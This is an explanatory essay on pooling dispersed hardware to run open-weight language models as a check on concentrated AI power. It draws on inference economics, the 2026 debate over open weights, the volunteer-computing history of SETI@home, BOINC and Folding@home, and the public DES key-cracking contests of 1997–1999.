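# Pooling Dispersed Compute to Run Open-Weight AI Models as a Counterweight to Concentrated Power

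## What does it mean to pool compute for running open-weight models?

Pooling compute means combining computer hardware that belongs to many separate owners, in this case to run open-weight AI models. A model's weights are the parameters set during its training. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* likens them to billions or trillions of numerical dials, which an algorithm adjusts until the system can predict and generate text. American AI companies generally keep the weights of their most capable models on private servers, and customers reach the model through an app. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights publicly, so anyone can download them and, with sufficient hardware, run the model privately or modify it.

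Holders of the same model can have vastly different amounts of hardware. Suppose a university department and a large company download the same model, and each running copy needs a machine with eight AI chips. The department owns eight chips and can run one copy, while the company owns eight thousand and can run a thousand. Each copy gives equally good answers, but the company can put a thousand of them to work on a problem at once. The company is a concentrated actor, meaning a single firm, government or small group that controls large data centres. A thousand such departments would together own as many chips as the company, but whether they could get as much work out of those chips depends on what happens inside the machines when a model runs.

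### How a model produces text

Running a trained model is called inference. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. Every request goes through two stages, which the research group Epoch AI works through with numbers in *Is a compute crunch coming?* During prefill, the chips process all the prompt's tokens in parallel and store intermediate results in the KV cache (for "keys and values"), so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, each depending on those before it.

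Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic at once, so its speed depends on how fast the chips can calculate. Decode requires little arithmetic per token, but the chips must read the weights from memory again at every step. Its usual limit is therefore memory bandwidth, the amount of data per second that can move between a chip and its memory. Epoch AI gives the example of a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips with a combined memory bandwidth of 576 terabytes a second. This rack takes 0.87 milliseconds to read 500 gigabytes (GB) of weights, so it spends at least 0.87 seconds reading weights to produce a thousand-token answer. Batching lets the rack use each reading of the weights for many simultaneous requests, but every request still needs its own KV cache, which is about 265 megabytes for a text of 8,500 tokens.

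Those are ideal figures. When Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 measured runs, the chips achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and only 30% of their rated memory bandwidth. The bandwidth figure also reflects the time chips spend exchanging data with each other, which is substantial even inside a single rack.

When machines are in different buildings, the network's bandwidth (the amount of data a link can carry per second) and latency (the delay before a message arrives) also matter. Text is small, so an ordinary household connection has more than enough bandwidth for prompts and answers. Latency is harder to reduce. A message takes roughly 35 milliseconds to cross the Atlantic, and the speed of light in optical fibre accounts for most of that delay. In the same time, the rack in Epoch AI's example could read its 500 GB of weights forty times. The delay hardly matters if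 every machine holds a complete model and only the prompt and the answer travel, but it matters a great deal if the machines each hold a piece of the model and have to exchange results for every token.

Analysts often compare hardware of different makes and ages in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022. The unit usually reflects arithmetic speed. It leaves out memory size, memory bandwidth and the links between chips, all of which decode depends on. A thousand gaming cards in a thousand homes might add up to one or two hundred H100e, but no single card could hold a large open-weight model.

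### Kimi K2.6 and its successors

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a useful running example because Epoch AI's calculation uses it. Moonshot AI's documentation, *Kimi K2.6*, lists one trillion parameters in total, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. The model is a mixture-of-experts, in which most of the parameters sit in blocks called experts. Each layer has 384 experts, and each token passes through eight of them plus one that all tokens share. At four bits (half a byte) per parameter, the whole model takes up 500 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so holding the weights takes seven of them, and in practice eight, to leave room for the KV caches.

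When a pool serves a single user, the chips read only about 16 GB of weights for each token, which modest hardware can manage. But the next token may go to different experts, so the pool must keep all 500 GB quickly accessible.

When Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, it ranked first among open-weight models on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. It scored 54 points, against 57 for the best models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K2.6*, 2026). Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, came out in July and scored higher on the same tests while using 21% fewer output tokens (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But it is nearly three times the size, with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*). An improved version of the same size, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed in the autumn, and TechNode reported on 5 November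 that its weights were available to download (*Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). It leads the November ranking in Artificial Analysis' running comparison of open-weight models, *开放权重模型比较*. In December another Chinese developer, MiniMax, announced a model of almost the same size (Local Model Watch, *MiniMax-M4*, 2026).

The table below gives the published sizes. The last two columns are calculated from them at half a byte per parameter and 80 GB per H100, excluding KV caches.

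| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Size at 4 bits | H100s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 500 GB | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| MiniMax-M4 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | 1,370 GB | 18 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 377 GB | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 276 GB | 4 |
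| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 14 GB | 1 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 hold second and third place in the November ranking. They may well have passed K2.6 too, at a smaller size, but the ranking no longer includes K2.6 for comparison. Qwen3.8 27B, in the bottom row, fits on a single good gaming card and scores 20 on the current version of the index, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46. A pool of home machines can therefore easily run a weak model, with a full copy on every machine, or try to run a strong one, which no single machine in the pool can hold.

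Even Kimi K3.1 Pro, a strong open-weight model, trails the best closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) counted the days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores, and put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. A frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable models, has that lead in addition to its hardware.

### Four kinds of pool

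People have tried or proposed several ways to pool dispersed hardware. In each, a coordinator, which may be a server or a protocol, sends work to the participants' machines (nodes) and collects the results. The approaches differ in ownership, control and motive.

| Kind of pool | Who owns the hardware | Who assigns the work | Why owners contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer project | Mostly private individuals with home computers | The server of the organisation that runs the project | Support for the cause, curiosity, a place in the rankings |
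| Decentralised inference network | Unconnected owners, from hobbyists to small data centres | A protocol that the nodes follow, with no central operator | Payment, often in crypto tokens, or use of the network in return |
| GPU marketplace | Anyone with AI chips to let | The customer, who picks a machine from the offers | Rent |
| Cooperative | The members, jointly or each for themselves | Rules that the members have agreed | A share of the pool's output and a vote on its rules |

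Folding@home, which simulates proteins on donated computers, is a volunteer project, and Vast.ai is a marketplace. Not every project fits a single category. Petals, a research system that runs one large model across strangers' machines, resembles the decentralised networks in having no central server to assign work, but its participants have mostly been volunteers.

For anyone who wants a counterweight to concentrated power, the features in the table's columns matter more than the names of the arrangements. A marketplace pools hardware without a common purpose, and its chips go to whoever pays, which can include those who already hold concentrated power. Volunteers share a purpose, but they can withdraw their machines whenever they like, and whoever controls the server controls the project. Members of a cooperative have a standing claim on one another's machines, which is closer to what a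 counterweight would need, though they first have to agree on who may use how much.

### Do open weights disperse power?

The idea that pooled hardware could check concentrated power builds on an older claim that open weights spread power. People argued publicly about that claim in the summer of 2026, amid reports that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

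On 24 July more than two hundred companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argued that open weights increase competition among model developers and among suppliers of clouds, chips and applications, and that this competition keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". They added that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and to widen access to compute for startups and researchers. The request for wider access to compute suggests that open weights alone are not enough.

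Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days later, it published a response from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban, and he agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He disputed the letter's safety claims, particularly that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He also called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good that costs nothing "besides the compute needed to run them".

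In August, Amodei turned that qualification into an argument after the investor Gavin Baker accused Anthropic on a podcast of wanting powerful AI in very few hands (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Amodei replied on X that AI tends to concentrate power "structurally", whatever the regulations, chiefly because of the scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers use more compute. He thinks open weights help a little but are "nowhere near a sufficient solution", because they shift the concentration to those with the most compute and chips, who are roughly the frontier labs again and perhaps hardware makers. He would rather constrain the labs through rules that leave room for open weights.

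David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, replied that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize" and that a new regulator would create queues and handicap American firms against China. Sacks was disputing Amodei's remedy, not his point about hardware.

Other advocates argue more convincingly that holding the weights makes a user independent, even if it does not make the user strong. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily moved to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and, as Kahn notes, the British government later began to assess how losing such models would harm the country. Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, points to an Anthropic policy, since reversed, under which the company could silently degrade answers to users who seemed to be training rival systems. Nobody can cut off access to a model that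 runs on the user's own machine or silently degrade its answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes the stakes as the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs", but grants that the yeomen can use a model without being able to improve on it as a frontier lab can.

Another reply concerns the market for hosting. The November comparison by Artificial Analysis lists eighteen companies that offer Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a customer who dislikes one can switch to another. This is the kind of competition the letter describes, but it is weaker evidence about who owns the hardware, because a company that hosts a model may rent the chips from a larger one.

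Konwinski takes the hardware problem most seriously. He proposes a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money and equipped with "frontier-scale compute", where scientists could work on leading models without joining a private lab. He concedes that even a well-funded commons would have less money than the largest labs, but hopes that scarcity would push its researchers towards ideas the labs overlook.

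Amodei and his critics are partly talking about different things. His claim is about relative power. If two parties run equally good models, the one with a thousand times the chips has the advantage in any contest where quantity counts. The critics' best examples are about independence, which requires only a modest amount of hardware, so both sides can be right. Pooling, by contrast, starts from Amodei's premise that power follows compute, and combines the compute that the largest owners do not hold. For that to work, there must be enough of this compute, and it must be usable together. Amodei's argument assumes that at least one of these conditions is not met, but he gave no figures for either.

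Most of the participants have a stake in the outcome. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Yoav Artzi (2026) observes that open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, while Nvidia gains from having many customers that train and run models, none strong enough to design its own chips. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, thinks open models may reduce the concentration of power. But he warns against comparing them to open-source software, which relies on volunteer labour, because someone has to pay for a model's hardware and energy. He was writing about training, but someone also has to pay for the hardware and energy used in inference for as long as people use the model.

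### What would count as a match

"Matching" a concentrated actor could mean any of four things, and success at one does not guarantee success at another.

The most obvious measure of a pool is its total output in tokens per second. Epoch AI estimates that one rack of 72 GB200 chips produces about 400,000 output tokens a second from Kimi K2.6, given prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. It estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second. Most of that fortyfold range comes from the length of the texts, since long ones put a much heavier load on the hardware, so a comparison between a pool and a data centre has to use texts of the same length. It also has to use the same model, because a pool that produced more tokens from a poorer model might still get less done. Kimi K3, for example, used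 about 132 million output tokens on a set of tests where K2.6 used 166 million and did worse.

Total output is the right measure for a job that consists of many separate pieces. For a single long piece of reasoning, the speed of that one task matters instead, because each token depends on the last and a second machine cannot start before the first has finished. Data from May 2026, which the cloud company CoreWeave (2026) published to advertise its own first place, show eleven hosts serving the same model, Kimi K2.6, at speeds from 22 to 205 tokens a second. A task that requires 100,000 tokens in sequence would take about eight minutes on the fastest host and an hour and a quarter on the slowest. A pool could produce a billion tokens a second in total and still be much slower than the fastest host on such a task.

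The third yardstick is cost per token, which rises with the speed each user gets. According to the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis, a GB200 rack that serves Kimi K2.6 at 64 tokens a second per user produces 8,980 tokens a second per chip, at six cents per million tokens. At 103 tokens a second per user, output per chip drops to 1,545 and the cost rises to 33 cents. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* shows the same pattern for the larger model, where a fivefold increase in each user's speed, from 30 to 150 tokens a second, cuts output per chip to a fifth. A pool's cost per token should therefore be reported together with its speed. It should also include the owners' expenses, because volunteers pay for the electricity and the machines even if the tokens are free to the user.

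The last measure is reliability under opposition, which is how much of its normal output a pool can maintain, and for how long, when a powerful party is trying to stop it. The opponent might obtain a court order against the coordinator, outbid everyone else for rented chips, or flood the network with false nodes. Ordinary measures of uptime do not capture this, because a commercial data centre can have excellent uptime and still be shut down by its owner or government. That possibility most worries people who fear that a small group could use AI to seize power. A pool that did worse on every other measure might still be worth having if it kept running when commercial data centres were shut down.

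## What did volunteer computing achieve before language models?

Volunteer projects showed that very large numbers of strangers will lend their computers. SETI@home, which the University of California, Berkeley, launched in May 1999, searched radio signals from space for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. Its central server split the recordings into pieces called work units. Anyone could install a program that repeatedly fetched a work unit, analysed it with the computer's spare capacity and sent back the result. Each work unit could be analysed independently, so the home computers did not need to communicate with each other.

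In its early years, SETI@home ran on about a million computers. Together they performed 60 trillion arithmetic operations a second, according to *HEP@Home*, an early paper on BOINC, the platform that succeeded SETI@home's original software. A large conventional supercomputer of the time performed about 12 trillion.

### How BOINC distributes work

SETI@home's first software had weak security, and some participants cheated to earn more credit points or sent in fabricated results. Partly in response, the Berkeley team developed BOINC, first released in 2002, which lets any research group set up its own server and recruit volunteers. Anderson (2019), who led the development, describes the platform's design in *BOINC*.

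The volunteer's computer always contacts the server first, which lets the program work from behind a home firewall. The computer reports its hardware and operating system, and the server chooses a job and a version of the research software to match. Home computers differ so much that SETI@home kept 86 versions of two programs. The job runs at the lowest priority, so the owner's programs come first, and it saves its progress every few minutes in case the owner switches the machine off.

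Every job has a deadline, which can be a few weeks away if the work isn't urgent. If no result arrives by then, the server sends a new copy of the job to another machine. Before accepting a result, the server normally compares the answers of two unrelated machines, though it checks machines with a long record of correct answers only occasionally. A single server can hand out hundreds of jobs a second. After an outage, the volunteers' computers wait longer after each failed attempt to reconnect, so they don't overwhelm the server as it restarts.

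Volunteer computing is very cheap for the scientists. Anderson estimates that a large project gets one petaFLOPS (10<sup>15</sup> operations a second) for about $100,000 a year, and that the same capacity on Amazon's cloud would cost $42 million. But the volunteers bear much of the cost instead.

### Registered and active volunteers

In December 2018, Anderson estimated that about 700,000 devices were active in volunteer projects, with an average combined output of 93 petaFLOPS, or about 130 billion operations a second per device. A new home computer could reach more than 3 trillion at full speed, so the average device delivered about 4% of a new one's capacity. Many devices were probably slower than a new computer, and none was available all the time.

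Registration figures are an even less reliable guide to capacity. By March 2020, 1.8 million people had signed up for SETI@home, but only about 91,000 of them, or 5%, were still active. Rosetta@home, which predicts protein structures, has registered 1.38 million users, of whom fewer than 12,000 are active. Of the 4.5 million computers that have connected to it, about 23,000 still do.

Anderson also estimated how large volunteer computing could become. The world's two billion home computers had a combined peak of 6,000 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is a thousand petaFLOPS). Studies suggested that 5% to 10% of people who hear about volunteer computing take part, and that their desktop computers are available about 60% of the time. Those assumptions give 180 to 360 exaFLOPS, at least two thousand times what the projects had. Most of the hardware a volunteer pool could theoretically use therefore belonged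 to people who had never heard of such projects or weren't interested.

### The Folding@home surge

The protein-simulation project Folding@home, which doesn't use BOINC but works in much the same way, began in October 2000. *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009) reports that in about a year more than 40,000 participants contributed 10,000 years of processor time. About 30,000 devices were taking part at the start of 2020, the year when many people heard about volunteer computing at once.

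When the COVID-19 pandemic began, Folding@home turned to the proteins of the new coronavirus. It called for help on 15 March, and ten days later Merritt's *Virus War Goes Viral* described it as arguably the world's most powerful supercomputer. More than 400,000 new devices had joined within two weeks, according to the project's *2020 in review, and happy new year 2021!*, and the total passed a million in under three months. HotHardware's *Folding@home Storms Into ExaFLOP Territory As PC Warriors Battle COVID-19* reported that the project's published computing power rose from 470 petaFLOPS to more than one exaFLOPS within days. On 12 April it reached 2.43 exaFLOPS, or 2.43 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second.

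The project could not keep so many machines busy. Its director, Greg Bowman, told IPS News that the database ran out of simulations to hand out and that incoming data overloaded the servers. By mid-April about six terabytes of results were arriving every hour. Bowman wrote that moving data off the servers took staff time away from setting up new simulations (TechSpot, *Folding@home project passes 2.4 ExaFLOPS, more than the top 500 supercomputers combined*, 2020). The published peak therefore includes machines that were waiting for work.

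Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft, Oracle and several other companies helped Folding@home expand its servers. Their generosity suited a medical project that nobody opposed. A pool meant as a counterweight to large technology companies would probably also see its biggest rush in an emergency, but it could not count on those companies to keep its coordinator running.

### What the peak measures

The 2.43 exaFLOPS figure is for single-precision (32-bit) arithmetic. The documentation of FAHBench, a speed test for Folding@home's calculations, confirms that the project works at this precision. The usual ranking of supercomputers measures 64-bit arithmetic, which is more demanding, so the popular comparison with the top 500 supercomputers overstated Folding@home's relative performance. AI chips usually run models at 16 bits or fewer, so converting the peak into H100e without adjusting for precision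 would understate Folding@home's performance.

The published figure is also high for two other reasons. The first is how Folding@home counts operations, as its *FLOPS* explains. A graphics chip can compute an exponential in a single step, but the project counts the same calculation as 20 operations on an ordinary x86 processor, the type in most PCs. Its "x86" total credits the graphics chip with all 20. Most of the work consists of additions and multiplications, which count the same on both, so the x86 total is about twice the native one. In the figures for 25 March that AnandTech (2020) reproduced, the Windows machines had 0.68 native exaFLOPS and 1.38 x86 exaFLOPS.

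The second is that the website counted every machine that had returned a work unit in the previous 50 days, whether or not it was still running. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) counted only machines that took part within a three-day window. It found about 280,000 graphics chips and 4.8 million processor cores, and estimated a peak of 1.01 exaFLOPS. The native figures in the table are calculated from these sources.

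| Machines counted | Peak in x86 operations | Peak in native operations |
|---|---|---|
| Returned work in the past 50 days | 2.43 exaFLOPS | about 1.2 exaFLOPS |
| Took part in a three-day window | 1.01 exaFLOPS | about 0.5 exaFLOPS |

The lower row may be too low, because Zimmerman and colleagues deliberately assumed that every graphics chip was slower than a good one from 2014. Still, the spread matters when Folding@home is used as a precedent. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the 2.43 exaFLOPS figure without adjusting it to estimate how much compute a decentralised AI project might attract. On the strictest count, Folding@home's computing power was between four and five times smaller.

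Even so, the volunteers produced a combined 0.1 seconds of simulated protein motion, more than any laboratory could have afforded. A single processor core simulates roughly 20 nanoseconds a day, according to *A Trust-Based Approach for Volunteer-Based Distributed Computing* (2021). At that rate, one core would have needed about 14,000 years. The simulations showed how the virus's spike protein opens before it attaches to a human cell, and revealed more than 50 hidden pockets in viral and human proteins that drugs might target.

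### How the scientists divided the problem

Simulating a protein seems poorly suited to a volunteer pool because each step starts from the atoms' positions at the end of the previous one, much as each token in a language model's answer depends on the tokens before it. A million computers therefore cannot speed up one long simulation.

Folding@home's scientists get around this by running a great many short simulations from different starting shapes and combining them into a statistical map of the shapes the protein can take and how likely it is to move from one to another. The 0.1 seconds is the total of all these runs.

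Choosing good starting shapes still took several rounds, each depending on the results of the last. For the spike proteins, Zimmerman and colleagues ran 13 to 22 rounds of only 22 simulations each on Microsoft's Azure cloud, then sent the much larger batch of independent simulations to the volunteers. So even in the most successful volunteer project, some of the sequential work ran in a commercial data centre.

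### Why volunteers join, stay and leave

People volunteer to support research, use idle hardware, compete for credit points or stress-test a new computer. Folding@home ranks its users by the points they have earned, which *A Trust-Based Approach for Volunteer-Based Distributed Computing* describes as a way to persuade independent owners to contribute. But the rankings had existed for years when the project had only 30,000 devices. Zimmerman and colleagues attribute the later surge in participation to the pandemic, when many people felt helpless and welcomed a chance to act.

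Anderson recommends jobs that last about an hour, partly to keep volunteers interested, and notes that some lose patience with jobs that run for weeks. BOINC can award credit for part of a long job so that volunteers see some progress. Volunteers' laptops and poorly cooled desktops can also overheat when they run at full load.

At Folding@home, enthusiasm faded within months. Around the beginning of July 2020, a participant in the project's forum thread *Over 2 exaflops!* (2020) complained that computing power had dropped below 1.6 exaFLOPS and urged others to continue because the pandemic was "far from over". That level was about a third below the April peak. Participation had probably fallen further than this if the figure still included every machine active in the previous 50 days, because computers that stopped in late May would still have been counted.

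### Where the projects stand in 2026

BOINC has become much smaller. In August 2026 it had about 25,000 active participants with 131,000 computers, and averaged 15.2 petaFLOPS. Anderson's 2018 figure of 93 petaFLOPS isn't strictly comparable, because it covered all volunteer projects, including those that don't use BOINC. But Rosetta@home has also lost more than half of its active computers since September 2020. BOINC's remaining participants run about five computers each, whereas SETI@home's had fewer than two in 2020, so the volunteers who left seem to have been the casual ones.

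SETI@home stopped distributing work in March 2020, when about 145,000 computers were still active. Its volunteers could move to other projects but could not keep this one going without the organisers' server.

Folding@home continues at the University of Pennsylvania and released a new version of its software in July 2026. In late 2025 its developers judged that AI systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold had largely solved the problem of predicting protein structures, and they now focus on how proteins move. A large company with a better method had taken over part of the work that once ran on volunteers' computers.

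### CrowdGPT's launch

In December 2026 a rush of users crashed the server of CrowdGPT, a new project that trains a small language model on participants' computers. The model, *Crowd-v1*, has about 657 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as Kimi K2.6, and its weights take up roughly one gigabyte. Its download page recorded 712 downloads in a month. If downloads are any guide to the number of participants, the group that crashed the server was far smaller than Folding@home's.

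Training demands more of a coordinator than protein simulation does, because the machines have to keep exchanging updates to a shared model. Folding@home's computers contacted its servers only at the beginning and end of a work unit. In both cases, volunteers arrived faster than the coordinator could put them to work. New volunteers add processors but no server capacity, so organizers who hope for a surge have to prepare for it in advance.

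### The conditions the projects shared

The successful projects all had work that suited home computers. The downloads were small relative to the computation, and each job fitted on one machine. The devices in Anderson's count averaged 11.4 GB of memory, while the weights of Kimi K2.6 take up 500 GB. Each computer could also work alone for a long time, from tens of minutes to a few days at Folding@home, without waiting for data from another machine.

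Results were also easy to check. In the public searches for keys to the DES cipher, testing a claimed key took almost no effort, and BOINC projects could compare results automatically without a scientist looking at each one.

Finally, nobody was waiting for any particular result. BOINC used deadlines mainly to detect lost jobs, and a slow computer could still contribute. Anderson warns that shortening the deadlines to get results sooner may make the whole batch take longer, because fewer machines can finish in time.

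## What did the public searches for DES keys show?

Two years before SETI@home began, volunteers in the United States and Canada pooled their computers to search for a DES key. Their political aim was to show that DES, an encryption standard the US government endorsed, was too weak.

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) scrambles a message using a secret key, and the recipient needs the same key to read it. IBM designed it, the National Security Agency (NSA) took part in the design, and the government adopted it in 1977 for sensitive but unclassified data. Banks came to rely on it for wire transfers and card PINs. The method is public, so its security depends on the key, a string of 56 binary digits with 2<sup>56</sup>, or about 7.2 × 10<sup>16</sup>, possible values. Anyone who intercepts a message can try the keys one by one until readable text appears, which on average means trying half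 of them.

Cryptographers had predicted from the start that a machine could find DES keys by searching for them. In *Foreword to Cracking DES*, Diffie (1998) recalls estimating in 1975 that a $650 million machine could find a key in a week. He and Martin Hellman soon lowered the estimate to $20 million and a day. In 1993 Michael Wiener of Bell-Northern Research published a detailed design for a machine that would cost about $1 million and take three and a half hours on average, but nobody had publicly built such a machine.

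### Why RSA offered prizes

The strength of DES mattered politically because the US government restricted exports of encryption. Landau explains in *Communications Security for the Twenty-first Century* that companies could, with narrow exceptions, export only products with keys of 40 bits or fewer. Few wanted to maintain both a strong domestic version and a weak export version, so the limit also held back encryption within the US. From December 1996 the government let companies export DES if they promised to add "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain users' keys. The *Overview* by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, argues that this bargain could attract companies only as long as they and their customers thought DES was secure.

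Trei (2004) says in *DES* that he proposed a public contest to Jim Bidzos, the president of the encryption company RSA Data Security, in late 1996. RSA opened the first contest in January 1997, with a $10,000 prize for deciphering a message encrypted with DES. According to EFF (1999), RSA wanted to show that DES gave only marginal protection against a committed adversary. RSA also had a commercial interest in this argument because it sold encryption technology.

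### The four searches

The table lists the four winning searches. The average rates for DESCHALL and distributed.net are the number of keys tested divided by the elapsed time.

| Search | Machines | Average keys per second | Peak keys per second | Time | Share of keys tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DESCHALL, June 1997 | Up to 14,000 a day | 2.1 billion | 7 billion | 96 days | 24.6% | Volunteers' own computers |
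| distributed.net, February 1998 | Tens of thousands | 18 billion | 34.4 billion | 40 days | 88.4% | Volunteers' own computers |
| Deep Crack, July 1998 | One | 88.8 billion | 92.6 billion | 56 hours | 24.8% | Under $250,000 |
| Joint search, January 1999 | Deep Crack and nearly 100,000 PCs | 199 billion | 250 billion | 22 hours 15 minutes | 22.2% | Deep Crack, plus volunteers' own computers |

Rocke Verser, a contract programmer in Colorado, wrote the first DESCHALL software in his spare time. *A Brute Force Search of DES Keyspace* (Curtin and Dolske, 1998) describes how the three of them ran the project. A central server handed out blocks of keys, much as BOINC later handed out work units, and each computer asked for blocks it could finish in about half an hour. For most of the contest the server was an old 486 machine on a 28.8-kilobit line, which easily handled about 10,000 computers.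 The project recorded 78,000 internet addresses in total, but only about 14,000 on the busiest day. The 96 days are counted from mid-March, although Verser's team had announced the project a month earlier.

The volunteers' programs also got much faster. Trei (1998) had originally estimated that testing one key would take 10,000 processor cycles, but by 1998 the best software was more than a hundred times faster than that. Much of the gain came from bitslicing, which tests many keys in parallel on an ordinary processor.

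Export controls hindered the search. DESCHALL's organisers limited downloads of the program to people in the United States and Canada, because the rules treated it as a cryptographic product. A rival pool based in Sweden could recruit worldwide. It started later but still tested nearly 10 quadrillion keys, about 14% of the total, according to DESCHALL's announcement, which Gering (1997), in *DESCHALL Press Release*, forwarded to a cryptography mailing list. The two pools' volunteers competed when they might have divided the keys among themselves. The computer that found the key, a Pentium with 16 megabytes of memory, was working at about 1/28,000 of DESCHALL's peak rate.

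The next winner, distributed.net, was a standing network of volunteers who moved from one code-breaking contest to another. Its peak rate was almost five times DESCHALL's, but it was unlucky and had to search 88% of the keys before finding the right one. McNett (1998) announced the result in *The secret message is* and gave the time as 39 days, though EFF later gave it as 41. The start and end times in McNett's statistics are between 40 and 41 days apart.

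In July 1998 distributed.net competed again and lost to Deep Crack, a single machine that EFF had built from about 1,500 custom chips and controlled with an ordinary PC. By the end of the search Deep Crack had 37,050 working search circuits. Each circuit tested 2.5 million keys a second, compared with about one million for a 200-megahertz Pentium running DESCHALL's software. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) gives a budget of $210,000: $130,000 for materials and $80,000 for design, assembly and testing. Volunteers wrote the control software, and nobody on the core team of fewer than ten people worked on the machine full time.

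Deep Crack was so much more efficient because DES runs slowly in software and fast in hardware. An ordinary processor is built to run any program and does few things at once, whereas EFF's chips contained many copies of one simple circuit. Luck also helped somewhat, as an average search would take Deep Crack twice as long, according to NIST (1999), the government's standards institute.

### How much the crowd added in 1999

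For RSA's last DES contest, distributed.net and EFF joined forces. They were testing 245 billion keys a second when they found the key. At that rate a full search would have taken

2<sup>56</sup> ÷ (2.45 × 10<sup>11</sup>) ≈ 294,000 seconds, or about 3.4 days,

and an average search about 41 hours. They finished in 22 because the key turned up after 22.2% of the possibilities. At the final rate, that share would have taken only 18 hours, but the average over the whole search was lower.

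*DES Cracked in 22 hrs 30 mins* (Schear, 1999) passed on a notice from EFF's website that credited Deep Crack with 80 of 220 "mil." keys a second, evidently meaning billion. Six months earlier, the machine had reached 92.6 billion. If it contributed between 80 and 92.6 billion of the final 245 billion keys a second, its share was 33% to 38%, and the PCs supplied the other 152 to 165 billion. Each PC therefore tested roughly 1.6 million keys a second, so Deep Crack matched the speed of 50,000 to 60,000 PCs. Deep Crack also found the winning key, which it had about a one-in-three chance of doing.

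The crowd made a real difference. Deep Crack alone, at its average speed of the previous July, would have needed about 50 hours to test the same number of keys. But a second Deep Crack would have cost $130,000 for materials, since EFF had already paid for the design. Two machines, for about $340,000 in all, could have matched or beaten the nearly 100,000 PCs. Even at an assumed $1,000 each, those PCs had cost their owners around $100 million. The search used them for free because their owners had bought them for other purposes. That saving is the whole economic case for borrowing idle hardware, and the case weakens quickly once someone can buy equipment made for the job.

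### What officials made of the results

DESCHALL was the first public demonstration that DES could be broken, but government officials cited it as evidence that DES was strong. Nine days after the volunteers found the key, FBI director Louis Freeh and NSA deputy director William Crowell testified to a House committee considering a bill to remove export controls. Freeh said that thousands of computers working for four months might decrypt one message, an effort that would be useless in a kidnapping. Crowell said that finding the key had taken 78,000 computers 96 days, and that the same effort against a 64-bit key would have taken 7,000 years.

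Crowell overstated the difficulty in both of his comparisons. His figure of 78,000 counted every address that had ever taken part. A 64-bit key has 256 times as many possibilities as a 56-bit key, so searching the same fraction at the same speed would have taken about 67 years, about a hundredth of the time he gave. According to EFF, the committee then replaced the bill with one meant to do the opposite. In March 1998 Robert Litt, a senior Justice Department official, again cited the volunteers' 14,000 computers and four months to argue that the police could not break DES by brute force.

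Within days of DESCHALL's success, Gering worried that the announcement had dwelt so much on the size of the effort that the news coverage made DES look secure. In *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2021), Smid, who led NIST's work on a replacement for DES, remembers disagreement about whether computing power on that scale was practical for real attacks.

EFF built Deep Crack to answer such testimony, and the machine was much harder to dismiss. DESCHALL's volunteers had proved that breaking DES was possible, but it took a cheap device in one room to convince NIST, the government's standards body, that it was practical. After DESCHALL, NIST told federal agencies that DES, properly used, was still adequate for many applications. After Deep Crack, it wrote in the Federal Register (1999) that it could "no longer support the use of the DES for many applications", and cited the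 $250,000 machine and its 56-hour search.

The effect on export policy is less certain. In September 1998, two months after Deep Crack's win, officials at the White House's *Press Briefing by the Vice President* (1998) announced that companies could export 56-bit products permanently after a single review, without promising key recovery. They also allowed exports of stronger encryption to several groups of customers, including insurers and health organisations in approved countries. Landau connects the change directly to Deep Crack, but the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998) credits months of talks with industry, law enforcement and privacy groups. The vice president had called for more intensive talks in March, before the machine was public. Industry lobbying would probably have brought some loosening anyway. Deep Crack made it harder to keep treating DES as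 a dangerous export, though by then permission to sell DES abroad was also worth less.

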